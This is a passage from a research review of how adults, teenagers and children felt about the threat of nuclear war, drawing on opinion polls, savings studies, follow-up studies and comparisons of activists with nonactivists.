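Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, physicians and scientists, though praising the peace movement was also good diplomacy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista shows in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists had worked for years with Western colleagues who opposed the arms race, so protest may have influenced Gorbachev more through a few dozen experts than through the crowds in Bonn and New York. But he also had a weak economy to rescue, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had shown him what radiation could do.

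Private records from before each decision could help separate these explanations. If protest forced Reagan to make concessions he would otherwise have refused, his advisers' memos should show him citing Congress or the allies as the reason. If military pressure moved Gorbachev, Politburo notes should show him giving up the SS-20s because of the Pershings or the cost of matching SDI. If the scientists persuaded him, their arguments should appear in his reasoning before he changed his position, and officials who had not heard them should have been slower to agree. Memoirs are less useful because Reagan, Shultz and Gorbachev wrote theirs knowing that events had ended well.

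## Surveys of adults: what they believed, felt and did

Pollsters began asking about the bomb in 1945, and the answers they collected are the nearest thing to a record of how most Americans felt about nuclear war. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of adults but also some research on college students. She found that the typical adult's beliefs about nuclear war did not fit well with their feelings and actions.

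### What the typical adult said

The typical adult thought a nuclear war was fairly unlikely in the next ten years. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about a quarter of Americans called it very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest called it very likely or had no opinion. Estimates of the odds over a lifetime were higher, averaging one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey.

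These answers are less contradictory than they look. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, a one-in-three chance of war in their lifetime is about 1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over the next ten years, which most people would call fairly unlikely.

The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the armed forces would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked about food shortages and morale after an attack.

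The Pittsburgh interviewers also asked people what they pictured when they thought of nuclear war. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," one person said. The answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete detail, and more about ruined cities than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human suffering.

Most adults said they seldom worried about nuclear war, although they named fear, terror or sadness when an interviewer asked how it made them feel. In one study 77 percent supported a mutual nuclear freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. Most people opposed a freeze by the United States alone. Few supporters of a mutual freeze did anything to promote it, even sign a petition.

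Fiske's "typical adult" may also differ from the people who matter most here, those who expected nuclear war. If at least a quarter of Americans thought it was likely within ten years, that was some 40 million adults, and an average gives little evidence of whether they despaired.

### Expectations of war and the timing of protest

Fiske thought that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war, except those about their own chances of survival, had changed remarkably little in four decades. But expectations of war had swung widely. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collected the answers to a question Gallup asked for years, with small changes in wording, about whether a world war was likely within five years.

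| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Antinuclear protest at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | Hardly any |
| August 1959 | 19% | Test-ban movement growing |
| September 1961 | 53% | Test-ban movement growing |
| April 1963 | 24% | Test-ban movement about to collapse |
| June 1965 | 34% | Very little |

The peace movement did not thrive in 1951, when many people expected a war, but it grew in the late 1950s, when few did. This suggests that believing in doom is not enough to produce protest. Many people in 1951 also expected to live through the war, which may explain why they did not protest, but it cannot explain why the movement grew later.

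### Why people worried so little

Fiske compared the average American, who in effect saw about a one-third chance of dying in a nuclear war, to a friend with cancer who believed she had a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend seldom worried, joined no organizations and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, while others said she was in denial.

Therapists and psychiatrists often explained such calm as denial or psychic numbing. Some had patients with intense fears of nuclear war, but people who choose a therapist known as a peace activist are hardly typical. The images people described in the Pittsburgh survey were vague and had no people in them, which might be a sign of numbing, but people may also give vague answers to a stranger on the telephone. People readily said they were afraid when asked, which counts against numbing, or at least suggests that they hadn't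 pushed the fear far out of awareness.

Fiske was more sympathetic to the view that people were reasonable. Most did not believe citizens could prevent a nuclear war, and most people do little in politics beyond voting anyway. She wrote that if they were right about their lack of influence, their inaction was "not irrational." She also warned researchers who worried about the bomb against assuming that everyone else secretly felt the same urgency. But her argument explains inaction better than it explains calm, because people worry about many things they cannot control.

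The answers may also not have meant much. Many people may never have considered the odds of war until an interviewer asked, and "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea." *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup figures from the end of 1983, when 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50 percent or higher. Yet about half had told Gallup that same year that a nuclear war was unlikely within ten years, even though most Americans thought any major war would be nuclear.

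Someone who really believed in a 50 percent chance of world war every decade would see only a one in eight chance of avoiding one for 30 years, and would have little reason to pay into a pension. Plenty of Americans paid into pensions, which suggests that many of them did not fully believe their own estimates.

Inattention probably explains most of the gap between belief and worry for most adults. It fits their low interest in politics generally, and it doesn't require assuming a terror that surveys failed to detect. But the surveys can't rule out that some adults were numb, and if the odds they gave were partly guesses, the gap was smaller than it looked.

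### People who were calm for opposite reasons

The psychologist S. B. Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University tried to group people by what they thought about the nuclear threat as well as how much they worried about it. Fiske describes five of their types.

| Type | View of nuclear war | Reported feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Human goodness will prevent it | Little thought, worry or anxiety |
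| Hedonist | It is likely, so enjoy life now | A strong effect on their lives, but only moderate worry |
| Altruistic fatalist | It is quite possible and nobody can prevent it, so do good in the meantime | Little anxiety or effect on their lives |
| Deterrentist | It is moderately likely, and a strong arsenal can prevent it | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmist | Disarmament is the way to prevent it | The most thought, worry and anxiety |

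In a poll about worry alone, both romanticists and altruistic fatalists would appear calm. But a warning might change a romanticist's mind, while an altruistic fatalist already accepts that the danger is real and needs a reason to think someone can reduce it. The altruistic fatalists had not despaired, since they still saw a point in helping others. The hedonists seem closer to despair, although they had given up on the future rather than on life.

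Fiske called this evidence preliminary. It cannot show whether worry turned people into disarmists or whether disarmists worried because they thought about the subject so much. The same problem affects findings that nuclear anxiety was associated with low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of social support. The threat of war may have made some people more vulnerable, but people who were already vulnerable may also have focused on the threat.

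### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suddenly made the danger of nuclear war much harder to ignore. Popular accounts describe something close to panic. The political scientist Richard Neustadt said that students at Harvard "were literally scared for their lives," and a student at the University of Michigan reported feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless."

By luck, researchers at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago had interviewed people in several small Illinois communities that spring. They re-interviewed 547 of them in two of the communities between October 27 and November 4. Smith compares the two sets of answers.

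| In the past week | Spring 1962 | Missile crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about the atomic bomb or fallout | 27% | 65% |
| Thought about their health | 67% | 52% |
| Thought about death | 37% | 29% |
| Felt depressed or very unhappy | 30% | 29% |
| Felt nervous or tense | 51% | 54% |

The crisis made nuclear war far more prominent in people's minds but had little effect on their moods. They had fewer pleasant feelings than in the spring but no more unpleasant ones overall, and slightly more rated their lives as very happy. Of those asked about their drinking, 21 percent had drunk more than usual and 4 percent had drunk less.

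During the crisis, people thought more about the bomb but less about death, money, health, work and marriage. The drop in thoughts about death could be read as numbing, but the crisis may simply have drawn attention away from other concerns.

Only 11.5 percent had changed any of their activities because of Cuba, and about 4 percent had done anything for their safety. When interviewers asked what had been most on their minds, about twice as many people mentioned possible military service, their own or a relative's, as mentioned surviving a war. Their inaction is weak evidence of paralysis, though, because someone in a small Illinois town could do little that was useful in a week.

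Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their agreement on October 28, so most of the interviews probably took place after the worst of the crisis had passed. By then 55 percent were less worried than when they first heard the news, and people may have remembered the week as calmer than it was. No national survey measured the fear of war at its height. The two communities also did not represent New York or Washington, where people had more reason to expect a bomb.

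Fear may have influenced what people wanted the government to do. In September 1962, 51 percent of Americans thought sending troops to overthrow Fidel Castro would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Of these, 19 percent favored an invasion, compared with 36 percent of those who thought such a war unlikely. But people who already opposed an invasion may also have been readier to believe it would lead to war.

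The alarm did not last. By April 1963 only 5 percent expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Smith found for the 1950s and 1960s. By September only 3 percent named Cuba as the country's most important problem, down from 31 percent the previous November. Many people seem to have concluded that the next crisis would also pass without a war.

### Did fear of war make people save less?

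Survey answers may not reflect what people believe, so economists looked at how people used their money for signs that they expected catastrophe. Someone who doubts there will be a future has less reason to save for it, and spending the money now, unlike a peace march, doesn't depend on other people taking part.

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added the threat of war to a standard equation for predicting private saving in the postwar United States. He measured the threat by the Doomsday Clock's setting in some tests and by the amount of press coverage of nuclear war in others. Both measures suggested that Americans saved much less when the threat seemed greater, though he did not consider the tests conclusive. The Clock is a particularly poor measure here because it reflects what a magazine's editors thought and can correlate with unrelated trends, as it did with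 death rates.

Slemrod then compared nineteen rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). Where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4.1 percentage points lower. This effect is probably too large to be true. Between 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or higher fell from 52 to 29 percent. If the same ratio had held, Americans should have increased their saving by more than nine percent of income, but they saved a smaller share in 1989 than in 1983. Other things also affect saving, which makes the comparison between countries unreliable too. Countries differ in their pensions, taxes and habits, and nineteen cases are too few to separate these causes.

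Russett and Slemrod had better evidence because they looked at individuals. In telephone surveys in April and October 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money and more likely to be running their savings down. This held after they accounted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The finding makes it harder to dismiss stated fears as empty talk.

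It still doesn't prove that fear reduced saving. Impatient or gloomy people might spend freely and also expect a war, and the researchers could adjust only for the traits they had measured. Some people may also have saved less because they expected shortages or inflation rather than death. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, so those who still feared a nuclear war may have been unusual. A stronger study would have followed the same households through the early 1980s to see whether they saved less as their fear grew.

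Even if the effect was real, people could save less without despairing. Saving less is sensible for someone who thinks the future is less certain, and that person might still go to a rally.

### Research since the Cold War

Later research has done little to settle these questions. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Kause, Fischer and colleagues searched for studies published from 1987 to January 2024 and found 256 suitable articles. Most appeared around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Psychologists wrote many of the earlier ones, often about anxiety and activism, while political scientists wrote more of the recent ones, often about whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons.

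Only 22 percent of the articles used samples that represented the general population. Researchers also tended to invent their own questions. Just 8 percent of the articles measured beliefs with a scale that someone had tested for validity, and the figures were 3 percent for feelings and 4 percent for actions. When two studies ask about "worry" in different words, a difference between their results may come from the wording. Four studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. (The practice was rare in psychology before the 2010s, so this is a fairer criticism of the recent work than of the older studies.)

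Of the 483 authors, 84 percent had written only one of the articles, which means few researchers stayed with the subject long enough to check and improve on their own results. The search left out raw polls and anything not in English, so it may have missed useful evidence. Only nine articles studied activists. Astrid Kause, who led the work, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* that she particularly wants to know what motivates people to join antinuclear campaigns, and that psychologists have studied this far less than climate activism.

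The same article describes a survey of almost 600 university students in the Czech Republic, conducted after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The researchers adapted questions from the Cold War because they found no tested modern ones. Around 40 percent of the students felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war and thought one was very possible in their lifetimes. Students who followed the news more often were more anxious in general, but the researchers questioned them only once, so they could not tell whether following the news caused the anxiety or resulted from it.

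## Studies of children and teenagers

Most adults told pollsters that they seldom worried about nuclear war. Teenagers gave more alarming answers, and in the early 1980s psychiatrists cited those answers before Congress as a sign that the arms race was harming the young. The studies varied widely in quality, but the better ones suggest that worry about the bomb was distinct from despair over it, and that the two were often found in different people.

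### The first questionnaires

The psychologists Milton Schwebel and Sibylle Escalona each surveyed young people in the early 1960s. Both found that young people feared nuclear war and that many children expected the bomb to go off, according to an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson (1984).

In *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, Escalona (1964) reports that she and her colleagues asked 311 New Yorkers aged 10 to 17 what the world might be like in ten years, how they would like it to be different, and what they would ask for with three wishes. The questions deliberately did not mention war. The children wrote about flying cars, trips to the moon and a machine that tells you what to do each day. But one 12-year-old wrote, "Maybe there will be no such thing as a world," and 218 of the children, or 70 percent, brought up war and peace.

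The 70 percent includes children who hoped for peace as well as those who expected war. Some of them answered around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Escalona called the work a pilot study and drew no general conclusions from it, even about New York.

She theorized, though, that children suffered less from fear itself than from the example adults set. Children learn how to be adults by watching them. In her view, they mostly saw adults respond with evasion and lethargy, sometimes with despair, and rarely saw one face the danger and act without being sure of success. She did not test this, but her theory implies that children with active parents should be more hopeful than others.

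Research then nearly stopped until the late 1970s, much as protest did. In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear developments. For the task force, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed 1,143 students, mostly teenagers, in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore between 1978 and 1980. Most students in the 1980 group thought a nuclear war was possible, and a substantial minority thought it likely. Very few had taken an active position on the issue.

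In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) acknowledges that he and Mack had not sampled schools systematically for this work. They had also asked only about nuclear matters, so the students knew what interested the researchers, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the students worried more about the bomb than about exams.

These flaws can make a large difference to the results. In a later study, Beardslee and others interviewed 31 Boston teenagers about nuclear weapons, and all 31 said the weapons affected their lives every day. When researchers in Toronto hid their nuclear questions among many others, 10 percent of students reported thinking about nuclear war daily. The questions and cities differed, but teenagers who have agreed to an interview about nuclear weapons are unlikely to say they hardly ever think about them.

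### Larger surveys and better questions

The best American figures come from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey of high school seniors. Jerald Bachman and his colleagues questioned more than 16,000 seniors each spring in a representative sample of about 130 schools. Beardslee reports their results for 1976 and 1982.

| Seniors who… | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Often worried about the chance of nuclear war (boys) | 7.2% | 31.2% |
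| Never worried about it (boys) | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be mankind's fate in their lifetime (boys) | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Agreed with the same statement (girls) | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war more than quadrupled, while the share who expected annihilation grew by about half. In 1976 more than three times as many boys expected annihilation as often worried about nuclear war, so at least two thirds of those who expected it did not worry about it often. Like many adults, they could expect annihilation without thinking about it much.

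Most seniors still hoped for marriage, children and material comfort, according to *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, a summary of the same surveys through 1984. But in a national Gallup survey of 514 teenagers in 1984, a quarter said the possibility of nuclear war seriously affected their thinking or planning about the future.

Other researchers tried to find out how nuclear war ranked among teenagers' worries. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor's California questionnaire included it in a list of 20 possible worries, along with bad grades and a parent's death. In Finland, Tytti Solantaus and her colleagues included an open question about fears in a long postal survey about health, and 81 percent of the young people they wrote to replied. The American psychiatrist Eric Chivian and Soviet physicians gave a version of the California questionnaire to children at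 two Soviet summer camps. Beardslee reviews these and several other studies.

| Place | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago area | 356 high school juniors | Problems facing the world | About 20% voiced concern about nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| California | 913, aged 11–19 | Rate 20 worries | 58% worried or very worried about nuclear war, which ranked third |
| Toronto | Over 1,000 high school students | Name three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace, more than any other subject |
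| Finland | 6,851, aged 12–18 | Name three main fears | 81% named war |
| Sweden | 917, aged 13–15 | Rate a list of worries | 42% called nuclear war their greatest worry |
| Soviet Union | 293 at two camps | Rate a list of worries | Almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing |

No single one of these figures is a reliable measure of how many teenagers were frightened. The Finns named war of any kind, and someone asked for three fears has to name something, even if it doesn't frighten them much. In California, a parent's death and bad grades both ranked above nuclear war. Still, young people expressed concern about nuclear war even when researchers hid the subject among others.

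*Scandinavian Youth View the Future* (Raundalen and Finnoy, 1986) found that 65 percent of 12-year-olds ranked nuclear weapons first among ten problems, compared with 39 percent of 19-year-olds. Many in the older group chose unemployment instead.

### Worried and hopeful

Goldenring and Doctor found that the Californian teenagers who worried most about nuclear war were more hopeful than the others that it could be prevented. If fear of nuclear war led straight to hopelessness, they should have been the least hopeful. They also scored better on questions about self-esteem and adjustment, and had talked more often with their parents about nuclear war. The researchers found the same pattern among another 250 teenagers in the suburbs of southern California.

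In the Finnish survey, too, young people who thought they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. In Toronto, most students thought they had no influence over whether a nuclear attack happened. But those who felt fear almost every day were more likely than the rest to think they had some influence on politics, and they thought more about their own futures. Students who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning ahead.

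This pattern fits Witte's model, since people who control their fear by avoiding the subject may seem calm while feeling helpless. It also fits the simpler inattention theory, according to which some teenagers took little interest in politics and so neither worried about the bomb nor thought they could affect it. These surveys are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because teenagers who are suppressing their fear may give the same answers as those who are merely bored.

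It is also unclear whether the worry or the hope came first. Teenagers who feel able to do something may be more willing to think about the danger, or worried teenagers may read about it and learn that people are trying to prevent it. Confident, politically interested parents could produce both.

Chivian's comparison shows that people who are all worried can differ greatly in how hopeful they are. About 75 percent of the Soviet children thought nuclear war could be prevented, compared with 25 percent of the Americans, though the Soviet children were more pessimistic about surviving one. Almost all the Soviet children had taken part in officially organized peace activities, which may have made them feel they had some influence or may have taught them what answers visitors expected. They were also not typical, since one of the camps was for children chosen for outstanding achievements.

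The Norwegian and Swedish study gives some support to Escalona's idea about adult examples. Magne Raundalen and Ole Johan Finnoy questioned roughly 4,000 young people and asked them to write about the future, then sorted the essays by attitude. Of the first 1,800 essays they analyzed, 44 percent were pessimistic, meaning the writers were profoundly hopeless about peace and their own survival. Another 12 percent described problems as beyond the writers' control, and in 13 percent the writers refused to think about the subject. In about 13 percent, the writers listed many disasters and then said they were hopeful, without giving a reason.

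Only about one in eight showed what the researchers called "active hope": they were optimistic and could explain why. Typically, these young people or their parents had campaigned against nuclear weapons or worked for organizations such as the Red Cross. Taking part may have made them hopeful, though hopeful families may also be more likely to take part. The researchers acknowledge that a questionnaire devoted to the world's problems encouraged gloomy answers. Some schools also refused to allow the survey because they objected strongly to its subject, so the sample was no longer random.

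None of these studies recorded whether worried teenagers later took more action than others. Feeling able to influence politics may make someone more willing to join a campaign, but it doesn't ensure that they will take part.

### Nuclear concern and nuclear despair

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman used the Monitoring the Future surveys to show that "nuclear anxiety" was two things, *nuclear concern* and *nuclear despair*. Nuclear concern meant mainly how often a student worried about nuclear war. Nuclear despair was the belief that annihilation is coming and that there is no point in planning or acting.

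*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that how often seniors worried about nuclear war was barely correlated with whether they despaired. Worry and despair were also associated with very different traits.

| | Nuclear concern | Nuclear despair |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Interest in government, political efficacy, concern about other social issues | Alienation from politics |
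| Personal life | No comparable link with poor mental health reported | Low self-esteem, acting out, signs of poor mental health |

A scale that adds fear and resignation together can be misleading. A student who reads about missile talks every day and writes to her senator might get the same anxiety score as one who has stopped doing homework because he expects the world to end. A warning might give the first student another reason to write but strengthen the second student's belief that the world will end.

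But seniors who worried about nuclear war did not necessarily support the peace movement. They tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so some may have wanted a strong arsenal to prevent war, like the "deterrentists" among the adults Hamilton studied.

The survey's wording may also account for part of the contrast. It asked seniors how often they worried about "problems facing the nation," and nuclear war was one of the problems listed. Students who follow the news would naturally worry more about all national problems. A question about lying awake at night might have revealed more distress among the worriers. Despair by definition includes hopelessness, so its association with other signs of unhappiness is not surprising. These explanations account less well for the near absence of a correlation between concern and despair.

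Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987) surveyed 270 Midwestern teenagers and found that those who felt most threatened by nuclear war were more pessimistic about the world and themselves, and more skeptical that activism would work. This seems to contradict the hopeful findings, but the threat they describe covers how likely, uncontrollable and unsurvivable teenagers thought a war would be. That is closer to a belief in doom than to frequent worry, so the result may fit Diamond and Bachman's distinction.

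*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, also based on Monitoring the Future, concludes that young people did not become fatalistic as their worry increased, but tended to fall back on the view that nuclear war was not imminent. More of them did expect annihilation within their lifetimes, but for a 17-year-old that could still be decades away. The paper suggests that arguments about how soon a war might come could influence the public more than descriptions of how terrible it would be. This is plausible, but the surveys tested neither kind of argument, and telling people that war is near might also push some of them into despair.

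### Was nuclear fear a middle-class fear?

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist known for his books about children, challenged his colleagues in a speech at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1984. He said he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times. He thought quick questionnaires were useless for learning how much the bomb mattered to a child, and said researchers should always ask "who doesn't give a damn about the nuclear bomb?" Poor Pueblo children in New Mexico showed little interest in it, and black children in the Roxbury district of Boston talked about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. The children who feared nuclear war were mainly well-off, and many had parents in the antinuclear movement.

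Beardslee replies that Coles did not explain in his book how he chose the children or which interviews he left out. He also cites survey results that go against Coles. In 1982, 46 percent of black seniors expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. Seniors who did not plan to attend college were more pessimistic than those who did. Worry about national problems differed little by class. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 New Jersey high school students, found much the same answers at all economic levels. About a fifth of these students expected to die in a nuclear blast.

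Escalona's figures from the 1960s help to explain the disagreement. The share of children who brought up war or peace without prompting rose with class, from 39 percent in her poorest group to 62 percent in the lower middle class, 77 percent in the middle class and 100 percent in the upper middle class. (The poorest group excludes some children from Harlem, who were the most pessimistic of all.) Yet the poor children who mentioned war were at least as pessimistic as the others. Escalona thought that worrying about gangs, jobs and grades left poor children with less attention for remote dangers.

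The bomb therefore probably did come to mind less often for the poorest children, as Coles said, but he was probably wrong if he meant that they did not expect a nuclear war. In this report's terms, class affected salience more than doom belief. However, surveys of high school students may have missed the children he had in mind, since they did not reach teenagers who had dropped out.

### Did adults frighten the children?

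Other critics accepted that children were afraid but blamed the adults who reported the fear. Joseph Adelson, a psychologist, and Chester Finn, an education scholar, argued that amateurs had carried out most of the surveys, and that even the professional ones combined poor methods with political aims. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* endorses their criticism and extends it to school lessons. It compares the interaction between "peace educators" and schoolchildren to the Salem witch trials, in which children absorbed the hatreds of adults, who then took the children's accusations as innocent testimony.

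Some of the lessons were frightening. *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools* (DeAbreu, 1982) describes seniors at a Massachusetts private school who held hands and imagined that the person facing them would die in a nuclear war. In 1983 the largest American teachers' union published *Choices*, a junior high school course that began with a picture of a mushroom cloud and told teachers to admit their own fears. Commentary objects that such a course could create the fears it was supposed to treat.

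*Choices* also tried to make students feel that they could help. It told a story about monkeys on a Japanese island who learned to wash sweet potatoes. When the hundredth monkey learned, the skill somehow spread to almost all the others. Students were meant to conclude that they might be the hundredth monkey. Commentary rightly calls this nonsense. A false story may still make a child feel more able to influence politics, but perhaps only until she notices that one more person's awareness has changed nothing.

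The critics' complaint about methods applies well to the first questionnaires, as Beardslee and Mack had largely admitted, but not to Monitoring the Future, a professional survey about many subjects. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* even used the survey's figures to argue that adults were terrorizing children.

The dates also make it unlikely that the new lessons caused most of the fear. By Commentary's own account, leaders of the freeze movement began bringing the subject into schools in the fall of 1982. Bachman's team had questioned that year's seniors the previous spring, and worry had been rising steadily since 1976. A few teachers had started earlier, but hardly enough to change a national average.

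There is also little sign that parents talked their children into being afraid. About half of the Californians had never discussed nuclear war with their parents, and only 17 percent of the Swedish teenagers thought adults were very worried about it. Teenagers mostly named television, newspapers and school as their sources. Adults produce all of these, so in a broad sense the critics were right that children learned the fear from adults. But the news from 1979 to 1982 was about new missiles and a collapsing arms treaty, and children could learn about these without anyone trying to scare them.

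Psychiatrists like Beardslee drew the opposite lesson, that silence was the problem because it left young people alone with their fears. Patrícia Nabuco Martuscelli and three colleagues agreed in a 2026 study of children's drawings and poems about war from the archives of a British charity. They found images of nuclear destruction even though the children had been thinking about war in general. The University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children's Nuclear Anxiety* reports their warning that adults who avoid the subject can make children more anxious.

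Drawings can show what some children imagine, but not how many children are anxious or whether silence made them anxious. The university also contrasts today's fears for the whole planet with Cold War fears, which were often about particular enemy countries. But in the early 1960s, Escalona's 12-year-old wondered whether there would be a world at all, which suggests that Cold War fears could also be for the whole planet.

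The California results suggest that neither side was quite right about talking to children about nuclear war. Teenagers who had discussed it more with their parents were more worried but also more hopeful, so talking may do children some good even if it doesn't calm them. To test this, researchers would have to measure worry and hope separately before and after a course, and compare the students with others who had not taken it.

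### What happened to them later

When Beardslee wrote in 1986, no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness in young people. *Zukunftshoffnungen und Ängste von Kindern und Jugendlichen unter der nuklearen Bedrohung* (1987) analysed a survey of 3,500 young West Germans and proposed a "nuclear deprivation syndrome" that affected the developing personality. But surveying people once cannot show how they develop. Two research groups followed teenagers into adulthood.

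For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues asked Finnish high school students, in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. In 1995 the researchers gave those who had agreed to a follow-up a questionnaire that screens for anxiety, depression and similar problems. The analysis covered 626 people and excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991.

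| Feared nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Probable mental disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

After the researchers adjusted for general anxiety and immature ways of coping with stress, weekly fear still roughly doubled the odds of a disorder. The result changed only a little, which makes it less likely that nuclear fear was just a sign of an anxious personality. But high general anxiety was a much stronger predictor, and some other vulnerability could have caused both the early fear and the later disorder. The researchers say the fear may be a warning sign rather than a cause.

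The Finnish finding seems to conflict with the American finding that concern, unlike despair, was not associated with poor mental health. Differences in the questions may explain this. Finnish students who said they had felt fear several times a week were describing their own distress, while Americans who said they often worried about a national problem may have been describing an interest in politics. The Finnish students were also not asked whether they thought nuclear war could be prevented, so the study cannot show whether the hopeful worriers fared better than the rest.

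Boehnke and Wong (2011), in *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness*, followed young German supporters of the peace movement for 21 years from 1985, when they were 14 on average. At the start, activists had fewer worries about themselves ("microworries") and more about society and the world ("macroworries") than supporters who were not active. The non-activists who had thought the nuclear threat was high in 1985 reported worse mental health 21 years later than activists of the same age.

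Klaus Boehnke and Becky Wong conclude that failing to act against a threat one takes seriously is a long-term risk to mental health. Their result fits the idea that people cope better with a danger when they can do something about it. But the activists already worried less about themselves at 14, so they may have gone on to have better mental health even without activism. The study also compared activists with sympathizers rather than with ordinary teenagers.

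In a large national study that followed American teenagers into adulthood, those who volunteered or voted went on to have better mental health, while those who took part in activism went on to have riskier health habits, according to the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD). One of the researchers suggested that young activists may become frustrated when change comes slowly. The finding is a reason for caution about activism in general, but it does not directly contradict the German study, because the American study covered activism of every kind and risky habits are not the same as poor mental health.

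## How activists differed from people who worried and did nothing

Most people who feared nuclear war never wrote a letter about it, so worry alone was not enough to make people act. In the 1980s psychologists began questioning both activists and other people to find out what else mattered. Few of these activists were full-time campaigners. Fiske notes that some had only written to a member of Congress or given money to an antinuclear group, which was still far more than most people did.

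Researchers mostly compared activists with whoever was available, rather than with equally worried people who did nothing. Some of the differences they found may therefore be differences between worried and unworried people.

### Preventable or survivable

In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and planned how to get their families away. Activists thought people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. Survivalists thought the reverse. The table also includes the other two possible combinations of these beliefs, based on other evidence.

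| | A nuclear war is survivable | A nuclear war is not survivable |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can help prevent it | Possible reason to do both, though Tyler and McGraw named no such group | Antinuclear activists |
| Citizens cannot prevent it | Survivalists | The typical adult in Fiske's review, who did nothing |

Activists and survivalists each did what they thought would work. To the typical adult, neither protesting nor building a shelter made much sense. But some inactive people may have stayed home because they thought governments would prevent a war without their help, rather than out of despair.

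Survivalists rated war as fairly probable (another study found a different rating) but reported little worry. They tended to blame historical forces for the danger. Activists blamed governments for creating the risk but thought citizens could and should reduce it.

Survivalists also felt they had little control over their lives in general, even though they had prepared so carefully. But people who prepare for war do not always feel powerless, since the shelter owners of the early 1960s tended to be active in local affairs.

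### How far apart the two groups were

Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, gives unusually full figures. She gave questionnaires to 34 activists, mostly from peace groups in East Lansing, Michigan, and to 59 nonactivists. To measure action, she listed 15 activities and scored each from 0 for someone who would never do it to 5 for someone who did it regularly. Activists averaged 57 points out of 75 and the others 26. (People also got points for being willing to act and for keeping themselves informed, so this was not purely a measure of protest.)

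The table converts some of her other averages to a scale on which 0 is the lowest possible score and 100 the highest.

| | Activists | Nonactivists | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | 67 | 42 | 0.66 |
| Severity of a nuclear war | 88 | 72 | 0.57 |
| Conventional political participation | 71 | 47 | 0.65 |
| General sense of efficacy | 69 | 56 | 0.50 |
| Effectiveness of protest tactics | 58 | 48 | 0.50 |

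On the first line, 50 means an even chance of war. The activists averaged above 50 and the nonactivists below it. Expecting war was therefore at least as closely associated with activism as a sense of efficacy was. The activists felt no more depressed or helpless about nuclear war than the nonactivists. They gave protest tactics only middling ratings, so they can hardly have joined because they were sure of winning.

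The sample was far from random. Thirty-nine of the nonactivists were students in a course on social movements, and Darland thought their interest in the subject would make the two groups look more alike than they were. But the activists were nine years older on average and had about two more years of education, and either difference could affect a person's politics.

Her efficacy scale is hard to interpret too. The scales she had planned proved unreliable, so she built new ones from questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. The new efficacy scale included questions about whether people could influence events, but also about whether they followed news about government and enjoyed expressing their beliefs in public. A high score could just as easily reflect an interest in politics as a belief in one's own power.

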